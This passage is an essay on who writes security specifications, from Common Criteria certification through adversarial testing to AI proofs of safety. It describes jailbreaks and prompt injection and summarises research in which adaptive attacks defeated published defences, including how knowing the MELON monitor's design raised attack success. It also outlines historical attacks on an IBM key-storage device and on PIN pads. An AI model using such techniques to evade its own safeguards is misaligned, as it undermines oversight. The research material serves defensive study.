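The field of computer security has tried different specification authors and system examiners for more than 50 years. In 1970, a task force working for the US Department of Defense, chaired by Willis Ware, reported on how to protect classified information on shared computers. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, compare later schemes with this document, usually called the Ware Report. The task force recommended that technical experts inspect and test each system on behalf of a "Responsible Authority", the head of the department or agency that had to make the system work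 properly. The Authority, who would have to answer for a leak, would decide how long the tests lasted and how far they went.

The Ware Report also recommended that experts certify each installation as well as the design, and repeat the certification from time to time. A sound design can be badly installed, or run by an office with poor procedures. According to Murdoch and colleagues, the schemes that followed certify only designs.

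A well-known example is the Orange Book, a 1985 US government standard that graded systems from C1 at the bottom to A1 at the top. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US classified information, evaluated the products, and the government bought many of them, so vendors had little room to choose an easy test.

The arrangement was slow, though. Anderson and Fuloria report that a vendor needed a government sponsor to get into the queue, that an evaluation often took two or three years, and that certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. The Orange Book also dealt only with keeping classified information secret, so it would have been of little use to a bank that worried more about somebody altering a payment.

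European governments chose a cheaper approach, in which vendors paid government-regulated commercial laboratories to do all but the highest levels of evaluation. After the Cold War, this approach prevailed in the Common Criteria, whose first version appeared in 1998.

### Security targets, protection profiles and assurance levels

An evaluation under the Common Criteria starts with a document called the security target. The vendor normally writes it, and so chooses which part of the product the evaluators will examine, which security functions the product is said to have, and what is assumed about its surroundings.

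The security target may also claim to conform to a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a whole class of products, such as operating systems or firewalls. Buyers can then compare products that meet the same profile. In the early years profiles were optional, and anyone could propose one, including a group of vendors. According to *As You Like It!*, a blog post by atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories, groups dominated by developers used to write most profiles.

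The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, runs from 1 to 7 and describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked the product against its security target. At EAL7, the evidence includes mathematical verification of key parts. A higher level gives buyers more reason to believe the vendor's claims, but those claims may still be modest. Jonathan Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could get EAL4 certification for software that reliably paints it red.

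The vendor then chooses a laboratory and pays it. A national authority licenses the laboratory, reads its report and decides whether to issue the certificate. Murdoch and colleagues see an obvious conflict of interest, because vendors will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions. They report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a laboratory honest, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which an authority had revoked one. That could mean that authorities are reluctant to punish laboratories, or that the laboratories do good work.

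### Windows 2000

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system so far. The announcement gave the assurance level but did not name the protection profile.

The NSA, not Microsoft, wrote that profile, the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), adapting it from the C2 level of the Orange Book. It was meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidents and casual snooping, and it expressly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. It listed no threats, and it assumed that administrators were neither careless nor hostile and that users would cooperate. It also assumed that every other computer on the network was under the same management and followed the same security rules, which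 by itself rules out an ordinary Internet connection.

Shapiro, who worked on secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, explained that the profile meant not connecting the computer to the Internet, not running email, and not installing software unless you trust its developer completely. Shapiro also compared an EAL4 evaluation to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. The article concedes, "in fairness to Microsoft", that this was the most complete profile then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better.

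Some of this went too far. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, points out that evaluators at EAL4 do have to examine a sample of the source code, and should enlarge it if they find something worrying. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the official account by the US authority, records that the laboratory ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and added tests of its own where it thought Microsoft's were thin. (Microsoft exaggerated in the other direction when it spoke of "exhaustive testing at the source-code level".)

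More broadly, the defenders argue that critics were attacking a claim nobody had made. Jarvis says buyers should read the security target, not just compare assurance levels. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) explains that a certificate was meant to show only that a product had the security features its vendor advertised, not that it would meet a particular buyer's needs.

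This description of the scheme is fair but leaves out why vendors wanted certificates. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* quotes a US rule that, from July 2002, allowed federal agencies to buy commercial products for national security systems only if the products had been evaluated under an approved scheme. A certificate therefore made a product eligible for this market even if its profile assumed the main danger was absent. Microsoft later had Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 evaluated against the same profile.

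The vendor also had a say in what the profile meant. The profile called for two ways of managing security logs: letting an administrator choose in advance which events to record, and letting them search the records afterwards. Windows 2000 offered only the search. Microsoft and the laboratory raised the matter, and NIAP decided that the profile was meant to require either one, but that the standard format had no way to express this. The profile also required tests that the underlying machine was working correctly. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this did not apply because the hardware was part of the product under evaluation, and NIAP eventually agreed.

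NIAP published plausible reasons for both decisions, and nothing in them suggests deception. But the laboratory that Microsoft was paying to examine Windows had argued Microsoft's side about what the examination required. NIAP's report also differs from the NSA's assumption that users would cooperate, warning that they might try to get around the security controls. A buyer who read both documents would have found different threat models for the same certificate.

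### The software outside the IBM 4758 certificate

The requirements for IBM's 4758 key-storage device came from FIPS 140, a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but IBM chose which parts of the device to submit. Readers who knew the jargon could see the limits of that submission in NIST's *Certificate #35*, which names the product "IBM 4758 PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (Miniboot Layers 0 and 1)". Miniboot is the software that starts the device.

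The rules that mattered most to banks were in another program, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA). The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* explains that IBM supplied the CCA with the device by default, at no charge. The CCA was meant to prevent any single employee from obtaining a bank's most sensitive keys.

The flaw was in how the CCA handled long and short keys. Banks mostly used triple-DES, an encryption method whose key has two halves of 56 bits each. It encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right half, then encrypts with the left half again. If the halves are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption, leaving ordinary DES with a single 56-bit key. This was deliberate, since it let new equipment work with old. But a computer can try every possible 56-bit key, so the CCA blocked the export of a full-length key under the protection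 of a short one.

An attacker could get round this in four steps:

1. Have the device generate two short keys, each of which it stores as a pair of equal halves.
2. Find both keys by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. Join the left half of one key to the right half of the other. The CCA did not tie the halves together, so nothing prevented this.
4. Ask the device to export the bank's keys under the new key. Its halves differ, so the device treats it as full-length. The attacker knows both halves and can decrypt everything.

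The attack did not require touching the mesh, the resin or the X-ray sensors that had earned the device its certificate. In *Re*, a short reply on a security mailing list, IBM's Todd Arnold (2002) wrote that the company had fixed the flaw to the Cambridge researchers' satisfaction and that no attacks using the method had been reported. The case is therefore evidence about what the certificate covered, and does not show that any bank lost money.

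### The PIN pads that nobody certified

A protection profile that the device makers had not written alone failed to protect the British shops and customers who relied on it. APACS, the British banks' trade association, issued the profile in 2003 for PIN pads, the terminals into which customers insert a bank card and type their PIN. The profile required a pad to detect any attempt to add a PIN-tapping device "with a high probability", or to respond automatically in a way that kept the PIN safe.

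In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) tested two of the most widely used PIN entry devices, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece. Both models had passed Visa's evaluation. A model qualified if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device, or if planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost that much, take more than ten hours or be detected. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against the APACS profile.

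Neither pad met any of these requirements. In Britain at the time, the card and the pad exchanged the card's details and the PIN unencrypted over the same line, so a thief needed to tap only one wire. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional extras, and a bent paperclip pushed through a hole in the compartment's wall could touch the data line. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole and inserted a needle. With the stolen data, a thief could copy the card's magnetic strip and use the copy in a cash machine that still accepted magnetic strips. For a BBC programme, the researchers tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and read a journalist's card details and PIN.

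Both pads protected the banks' and merchants' secrets fairly well but left customers' data exposed. Banks often pushed the losses from fraud onto those customers.

Unlike the Windows profile, the APACS profile did cover the attack that mattered, but the checking failed. APACS had approved the Ingenico pad on the strength of a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. No national authority had reviewed the report or issued a certificate, a step that is supposed to keep laboratories honest. The pad was therefore "Common Criteria Evaluated" rather than "Common Criteria Certified", though the two terms sound much alike.

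Drimer and colleagues sent a draft to the organisations involved. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the national Common Criteria scheme, replied that the pad had never been certified and so was outside its oversight. It said that reports on certified products had to be public and that its own involvement in each certification counteracted any tendency for laboratories to compete by lowering their standards. It would object if somebody falsely called a product certified, but not if they called it evaluated.

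APACS defended the evaluations, saying they had found no vulnerabilities that needed further action. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had easier methods. It called the number of compromised pads in Britain "minimal" and said that the banks had detected these frauds quickly. The pads would stay in use. APACS also said that it knew of no credible evaluation method that made its reports public, although GCHQ said that the Common Criteria did. Drimer and colleagues responded to the claim about fraud by citing two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused defendants of stealing eight-figure sums, though the accusations were still unproven.

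GCHQ's reply is a reasonable defence of certification, since the scheme can hardly be blamed for a step that APACS skipped. It is much less help to the public, who could not be expected to know the difference between the two words. One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banking industry rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

Drimer and colleagues also doubted that any cheap, compact pad could have met the profile. They described a thin circuit that a thief could slip into the card slot to read the data without disturbing the tamper sensors. They had not built one, but could not think of a good defence. If they were right, the laboratory could either fail every pad on the market or overlook the problem. The banks could have reduced the difficulty by issuing cards that accept an encrypted PIN, but they chose cheaper ones, saving about $1 a card across 70 million accounts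 by the researchers' rough estimate. This is good evidence of commercial convenience, but not that anybody at APACS knew the pads were insecure when it approved them.

### Profiles that vendors cannot edit

The US authority, NIAP, now leaves vendors much less to write because it requires "exact conformance" to a profile it has approved. Other forms of conformance let a vendor add its own requirements or argue that a different solution is just as good. The official rules, in CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), do not allow an exactly conformant security target to add or change any requirements.

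The profile can still leave the vendor some choices. Some requirements may be optional, and others may apply only if the product has a particular feature. Choosing one option can also bring in further requirements. For example, a profile might let a vendor choose how its product encrypts network traffic, and then apply a separate list of requirements to each method. But the body that writes the profile, not the vendor, decides beforehand what the options are.

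Forbidding vendors from promising more than the profile requires ensures that two certificates for the same kind of product mean the same thing. According to atsec, buyers can then rely on them without much expertise in the Common Criteria. The drawback is that a vendor whose product exceeds the profile cannot use the certificate to prove it.

Some national schemes had been promoting exact conformance since 2011, years before the official rules for it appeared. According to atsec, the share of evaluations that used any protection profile rose from under 5 percent to over 70 percent in the ten years to about 2017, by which time exact conformance accounted for about 30 percent of all evaluations. These figures measure how widely vendors and authorities adopted the approach, not whether the products became harder to break into.

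Vendors still help write the profiles. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* describes "technical communities" in which government agencies, vendors, laboratories, consultants and academics draft them together. Atsec says the people who will rely on the certificates usually lead the drafting of profiles that demand exact conformance, whereas developers usually led the drafting of older kinds. The people relying on the certificates have a strong bargaining position, because US national security agencies must buy products that comply with NIAP's programme, and 31 countries recognise Common Criteria certificates.

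Once the wording is fixed, a vendor can still decide how much of its product the wording applies to. NIAP limited that choice in February 2025. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* explains that an evaluation must now include a product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". For instance, a vendor whose product connects to wireless networks may have to explain why it has not claimed conformance to the requirements for wireless clients. Atsec presents the rule as a response to evaluations that vendors had trimmed for convenience. If FIPS 140, a separate scheme, had had a similar rule, IBM would have struggled to justify leaving the CCA out of the 4758's evaluation, since banks bought the 4758 to enforce the CCA's rules.

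### Outside authors with interests of their own

An outside author may not want what the relying party wants. In the late 1990s, European governments were arguing about digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany thought the French proposals were insecure and would favour French suppliers. By Anderson and Fuloria's account, the French responded by writing a protection profile that suited their industry and having an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could object only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed. It let the French proposals through, and road safety suffered somewhat.

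Industry can also influence a profile that it does not control. After vendors lobbied hard, the European profiles for devices that create legally binding electronic signatures were aimed at smartcards. A smartcard has no screen or keypad, so its owner has to trust the computer it is plugged into. A virus on that computer can display one document and have the card sign another.

Even a body with the right founders can later let vendors shape its standards. William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894, and it began by testing products such as fire doors for insurers, who lose money when a fire door fails. Yet it wrote one of the vendor-shaped lock standards that overlooked bumping. It later set up a task force to rewrite its standards for locks and safes.

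When an outside body writes the specification, therefore, the developer can no longer promise only what it finds easy to deliver. The developer can still seek an advantage through the choice of profile and laboratory, the scope, and disputes about wording. The outside body's own interests also matter, as does its willingness to keep the text up to date. Microsoft's 2002 certificate, for example, rested on requirements that dated back to 1985.

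The Ware Report avoided much of this because its Responsible Authority ran the system, controlled the tests and would suffer from a leak. Murdoch and colleagues point out that this suited classified information, where one agency was in charge. In card payments, responsibility is spread across banks, card networks, manufacturers, shops and customers, and the customers often bear the loss with no say in the tests. Drimer and colleagues would prefer end users' representatives to evaluate the equipment, but accept that cardholders and small shopkeepers cannot organise themselves to do it. Their second choice is a hostile laboratory, backed by cash rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

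## The case for letting attackers choose the test

A developer that finds a flaw in its own product has to delay the launch, pay for a repair or explain itself to customers, and a laboratory that finds one may lose the developer's business. An attacker gains from finding a flaw, which is why Drimer and colleagues wanted a hostile laboratory. Some people would go further and let attackers choose the test, because they think only someone who profits from failure will keep looking where the developer did not. The developer would still state what the system is supposed to do, but nobody would have to list in advance the ways it might fail.

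### What makes a test adversarial

In an adversarial test, the attacker knows the design, picks the method, earns a reward for succeeding and is free to publish. The attacker should know the design because a determined enemy will learn it anyway, perhaps by buying the product and taking it apart. Cryptographers have assumed this since the 1880s, and they try to build systems that stay secure when everything except the key is public. Because the attacker picks the method, the developer can't prepare for a known list of attacks. The reward gives attackers a reason to carry out long searches that usually find nothing. Publication prevents the developer from hiding a bad result and lets other attackers build on it.

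Many commercial security tests meet only some of these conditions. A company may hire skilled testers but tell them which server to attack and make them sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Defences tested by their own authors

Machine-learning researchers have repeatedly compared what developers find in their own defences with what attackers find later. The early work concerned adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Changing a few pixels, too faintly for a person to notice, can make a model mistake one animal for another. Researchers proposed many defences against such inputs and usually tested their own.

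*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, none of them backed by a mathematical guarantee. The paper introducing each defence had reported that it withstood attackers who knew how it worked. Most attacks at the time relied on the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to an input will most increase the model's error. Seven of the defences interfered with that calculation but left the model's mistakes in place. Attacks designed to get round the interference defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

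By 2020, developers of defences knew that they should test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they examined, most of whose developers had tried to do this. They chose the defences as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. It does suggest that telling developers to attack their own work is not enough, though the later attackers may have been more skilled as well as more motivated.

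Language models brought new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against one or the other. Most of the defences had stopped almost every attack in their developers' published tests. But those tests usually replayed a fixed collection of old attacks, or used general-purpose ones that nobody had adapted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks, more than 90 percent succeeded against most of the defences. For example, the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent.

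An attack on a defence called MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew the defence's design. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether the model takes the same actions, which would suggest that hidden instructions are steering it. This relies partly on the attacker not knowing the second request. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know that request and 95 percent of the time when the attacker did.

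Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, their automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Because the second figure pools all the participants' results, it does not show that a typical participant did better than the program.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort a criminal would need to break each defence. They accept that filters which fail against a determined attacker can still stop a casual one. Nothing in the study suggests that the defences' developers meant to deceive anyone. Reusing a published collection of attacks was common practice and took less work than inventing new ones.

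Nasr and colleagues also advise authors to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, because authors are often best placed to find the weaknesses. This supports part of the case for the developer. The developer's knowledge is useful to an attacker, but the developer has little reason to use it against its own system.

### Telegram's prize contest

An organiser who invites anyone to attack a system can still decide the outcome by writing the rules. In December 2013, the new messaging company Telegram offered $200,000 in bitcoin to anyone who could decipher its traffic. Every day, a user called Paul would send a user called Nick a message containing a secret email address. To win, a contestant had to email that address the full text of the message and an explanation of the attack, according to *Telegram issues $200,000 in Bitcoins challenge to crack code* (Owano, 2013).

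Contestants could read the app's source code, a description of the encryption and a live log of Paul's encrypted traffic. Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ* adds that they could send altered data to the server. But they could not take over the server or intercept and change data passing between the two phones. If nobody won by March 2014, Telegram would consider providing tools for "more complicated active attacks".

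Moxie Marlinspike, a cryptographer who was developing a rival messaging app, responded by publishing a deliberately terrible protocol and challenging Telegram's developers to break it under similar conditions. The protocol used obsolete components and took its random numbers from a generator that many experts suspected of containing a backdoor for the NSA. It also never checked whose encryption key it had received, so anyone who could intercept and change the messages could substitute their own key and read everything. Marlinspike argued that even this protocol would survive a contest in which attackers could only watch the traffic.

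Marlinspike's example was imperfect. His protocol used an 896-bit public key when the largest such key that researchers had publicly broken was 768 bits, so a very well-funded eavesdropper might have broken it. The protocol would also have had to repeat a 128-bit key to cover a longer message, which is a serious weakness even against someone who only listens. But the objection to the rules did not depend on these details, and a flaw in Telegram's own protocol soon illustrated it.

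Telegram's "secret chats" were supposed to be unreadable even to Telegram. The two phones agreed on a key by exchanging numbers through the company's server. A dishonest server could have set up a separate key with each phone and passed messages between them, reading everything. To guard against this, each phone displayed a picture derived from its key, and users could check that their pictures matched.

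But Telegram had added a step in which each phone combined its key with a number from the server. Valsorda explains in *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I've Ever Seen* that this let the server make the two keys match. The step used XOR, which compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the server shares the key 0110 with Alice and 1100 with Bob. It sends Bob 0000, which leaves his key unchanged, and sends Alice 1010, which turns her key into 1100. Alice and Bob now see the same picture, and the server can read their messages.

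A user of a Russian technology website found this flaw within days of the contest's launch. Contestants could not act as the server, so the discovery could not have won the prize, as Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) acknowledged. Telegram paid the finder $100,000 anyway and later removed the step. The company deserves some credit for publishing the code and protocol, which made the discovery possible.

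Telegram said the extra number was there to protect phones that generated poor random numbers. Valsorda finds this unconvincing, because the number gave no protection against the server, the one party secret chats were meant to exclude. But he allows that the flaw may have come from incompetence, and no one can tell from the flaw alone whether it was an error or a backdoor.

Nobody won the first contest. Telegram then offered $300,000 in a second one and let contestants act as the server, which answered the main objection. According to Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends*, nobody won that one either. In spring 2015, Jakobsen and Orlandi of Aarhus University audited the app. They report in *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto* that its encryption failed a standard definition of security, because an attacker could change an encrypted message into a different one that still decrypted to the same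 text. They stressed that the weakness was theoretical and that they saw no way to use it to read messages.

Their finding would not have won either prize, since Telegram was paying for deciphered messages. That was reasonable, because most users care mainly about whether others can read their messages. But even when attackers choose the method, somebody has to define a successful attack, and in these contests the developer did.

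### HAWK and the open competition

The US competition for new digital signatures had much looser rules. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Large quantum computers could break most current signature schemes, so in 2022 NIST asked for new ones. There were 40 candidates in mid-2023 and 14 in October 2024, according to PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). Nine remained in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

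Anyone could attack the candidates with any method, and NIST published all relevant comments in full. In December 2025, Liu invited people on NIST's behalf to look for errors in the specifications and security proofs as well (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Attackers could therefore challenge both what a designer had promised and whether the scheme met that promise.

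One of the nine candidates, HAWK, had small signatures and ran fast. It relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. To recover a HAWK key, an attacker has to work out how one lattice is a disguised version of another. HAWK's designers had proofs linking its security to the difficulty of this problem, but the difficulty itself was an assumption. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen observes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop on cryptographic attacks, that the proofs became more rigorous over the years while the assumption beneath them became less clean.

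Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would let an attacker recover the key by working in a lattice about half the size, but they did not know how to find one in HAWK. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised it on managing the project. By Anthropic's count, HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

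The designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, for people to practise attacking. The attack cut the expected work of breaking it from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code should break HAWK-256 in less than four hours on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far beyond any computer. But doubling HAWK's size to restore the lost security would have removed its main attraction, its efficiency. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it.

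The designers seem to have made an honest mistake. Léo Ducas, one of the team, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that they knowingly took a risk by pushing for maximum efficiency and "went one step too far". He adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The competition might therefore have soon exposed the weakness even without the AI model.

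Other attackers had been testing HAWK too. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted a separate claim in its specification, that HAWK had certain extra security properties without modification. In June 2026, another group had proposed an attack that would have been much faster than Anthropic's if four unproven assumptions were true. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models and concluded that one of the assumptions was false, which a member of the group later accepted. Attackers who gain from success can also be wrong about whether they have succeeded, so somebody has to check attacks as well as defences.

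### Hostile laboratories and rewards for flaws

Anyone could study HAWK's published design, but most products are harder to access. Drimer and colleagues note that manufacturers had offered more than 200 types of PIN pad for sale in Europe, and that their own study was the first open evaluation of any of them. The researchers had to keep the identities of shopkeepers who helped them secret, because the shopkeepers feared retaliation from their banks. Criminals had easier access because they could set up fake merchant accounts and were willing to take more risks.

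Drimer and colleagues proposed paying anyone who found a flaw in a certified product that the public was forced to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 for a product certified at EAL3 and $100,000 for one at EAL4. Finders would have to disclose the flaw responsibly, which would limit the danger to users in the meantime.

The money would come from the certification body that licensed the laboratory, not from the vendor or the laboratory. The certification body would then lose money when a laboratory was careless, which would give it a reason to discipline the laboratory. This addresses the complaint that national authorities never revoke a laboratory's licence. The certification body could in turn require vendors to put up a deposit against flaws.

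It also differs from an ordinary bug bounty, in which the vendor pays. Telegram, for example, offers $100 to $100,000 or more, depending on severity, for reports that lead it to change its code or configuration. Under such a rule, a vendor that disputes whether something is a flaw can leave its product unchanged and owe nothing.

The size of the reward determines which flaws people will look for. Suppose an attacker has a one in four chance of finding a flaw. A $10,000 reward then justifies spending up to $2,500 on the search, and a $100,000 reward up to $25,000. The larger budget would easily cover a few second-hand PIN pads and some weeks of work, but not a search as expensive as the one that found the attack on HAWK. Anthropic had another reason to pay for that search, because it benefits from showing what the AI models it sells can do.

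### When nobody finds a flaw

A successful attack is easy to interpret, especially if anyone can run it, but a failed one is much harder. Nasr and colleagues write that such tests can never prove a defence robust, only fail to prove it broken.

Attackers' failure can still be evidence that a system is safe, if they had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and attackers would have a 90 percent chance of finding it if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability of a flaw drops to about 9 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance of finding it, the probability drops only to about 47 percent. In Telegram's first contest, nobody could have won by using the flaw in secret chats, so the unclaimed prize was no evidence that secret chats were free of it.

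That chance also depends on what attackers know how to do at the time. In 2023 and 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for breaking sample keys of an encryption method called McEliece. It rated each key by how long a brute-force search would take. By the May 2024 deadline, the highest-rated key anyone had broken was rated 83. In 2026, Saarinen used a method that came out of experiments with AI to break a key rated 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The method works only on keys with unusual settings and does not threaten standard McEliece, but those keys had looked unbreakable two years earlier.

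Some harms are also too dangerous to try out. Breaking HAWK-256 hurts nobody, but testers can't set fire to an occupied aircraft to check its safety case. They must instead use a stand-in, such as a simulator or a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, as governments often do when they test frontier AI models. If the developer decides whether the stand-in is realistic enough, it is again choosing part of the specification. Attackers may also overlook failures that nobody would cause on purpose, such as the Nimrod's leaking fuel, which resulted from the aircraft's design and age.

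### Cheap AI attackers

Skilled attackers are scarce, but AI might change that. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. It also says that too few people have ever studied the problems that public-key cryptography depends on. If a model can be that thorough cheaply, it could seriously examine products that no expert has had time to attack.

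HAWK is only modest evidence for this, since human researchers had already done most of the preparatory work. Anthropic also reported its strongest results, so it is unclear how often the model failed. The benchmark CryptanalysisBench helps show failures as well as successes because it gives every model the same 191 tasks. According to The Hacker News, five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the schemes in its easier tier and six to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one.

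Checking the results may become most of the work. Anthropic's model also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model took about a week to find it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct, because nobody can run the whole attack. Unless checking gets faster too, developers could receive more reports of flaws than they can assess.

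A better test would start with a random sample of products that had passed their developers' own evaluations. An AI attacker would get the full design of each and a fixed budget, and the organisers would report every attempt, including the failures. To change the balance, the attacker would have to break many of these products for less than a typical bounty, including some that human experts had tried and failed to break. The surviving products would also have to be much harder to break over the following years than products that had only passed their developers' tests, because otherwise a buyer would learn very little from a product's survival.

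Even a strong result would apply only to attackers with enough access. In Telegram's first contest, neither an AI system nor a human could have acted as the server.

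## The dispute over whether safety can be specified at all

Changing who writes a specification helps only if somebody can write a good one. Sceptics doubt that anyone can. They think any precise statement about safety in the real world will leave out something important, so they consider the question of who writes it secondary. Their opponents think that engineers can specify enough to keep dangerous systems under control, and that AI is making the proofs practical.

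### The classic objections to program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use it in other work, which tends to expose mistakes. They thought nobody would read proofs about programs, because these are long and dull, so the mistakes would stay hidden. They added that specifications of real software are also long, intricate and always changing.

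Machine checking largely answers the complaint that proofs go unread. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay in favour of formal methods, points out that people then need to read only the short statement of the theorem, though they still have to judge whether it is the right one.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, made the different objection that a proof is about an abstract program, while a running program is a physical process in a machine. Logic can show what follows from a description of the machine, but checking that a real machine fits the description requires observation. Most defenders of verification accept this but disagree with the sceptics about how much it matters. seL4's published list of hardware assumptions is one way of dealing with the problem.

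### Compilers, browsers and PDF files

Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones in *Specifications Don't Exist*. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), would cost an absurd amount, but computer scientists know how to do it because they have already verified a different compiler. Nobody knows how to verify a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser should do.

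Galois lists five marks of a useful specification. Such a specification uses fairly simple mathematics, helps people reason about the system, and describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. The system's designers and users agree on it, and it changes little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read structured data) suit this kind of specification well, but most other systems do not.

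Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format, but the finished specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what Galois thought they should do. The format looks like a good candidate for formal specification because it has a well-maintained standard and many working implementations. But users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it a little differently. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad.

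Galois predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Proofs have since become much easier to produce. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist, using AI agents on consumer subscriptions, took a verified system from application software to a chip design ready for manufacture in five weeks. The author does not claim that other researchers could do the same. But if proof no longer takes most of the effort, it should soon become clear whether engineers do get stuck.

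### World model, specification and verifier

The most developed answer to the sceptics is a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. ChatGPT's developer tested it for months, for example, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose three components:

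- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The proof needs a world model because a proof about outputs alone establishes little about harm. A command to open a valve may be harmless or deadly, depending on what is in the pipe. The world model is therefore one of the safety claim's assumptions.

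The evidence can be probabilistic rather than an absolute proof. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a plan provably meets the specification for n steps in the model, it will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends on the value of ε, which somebody has to justify.

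Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3. The researchers concede much of the sceptics' case about the higher levels. "Harm" is vague, and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the world. A measurable stand-in for harm may also stop tracking it once a capable AI system optimises for the stand-in.

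Under the proposal, the specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The public might, for instance, set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. The developer of a system above some level of risk or capability would then have to show that the system stays within those limits.

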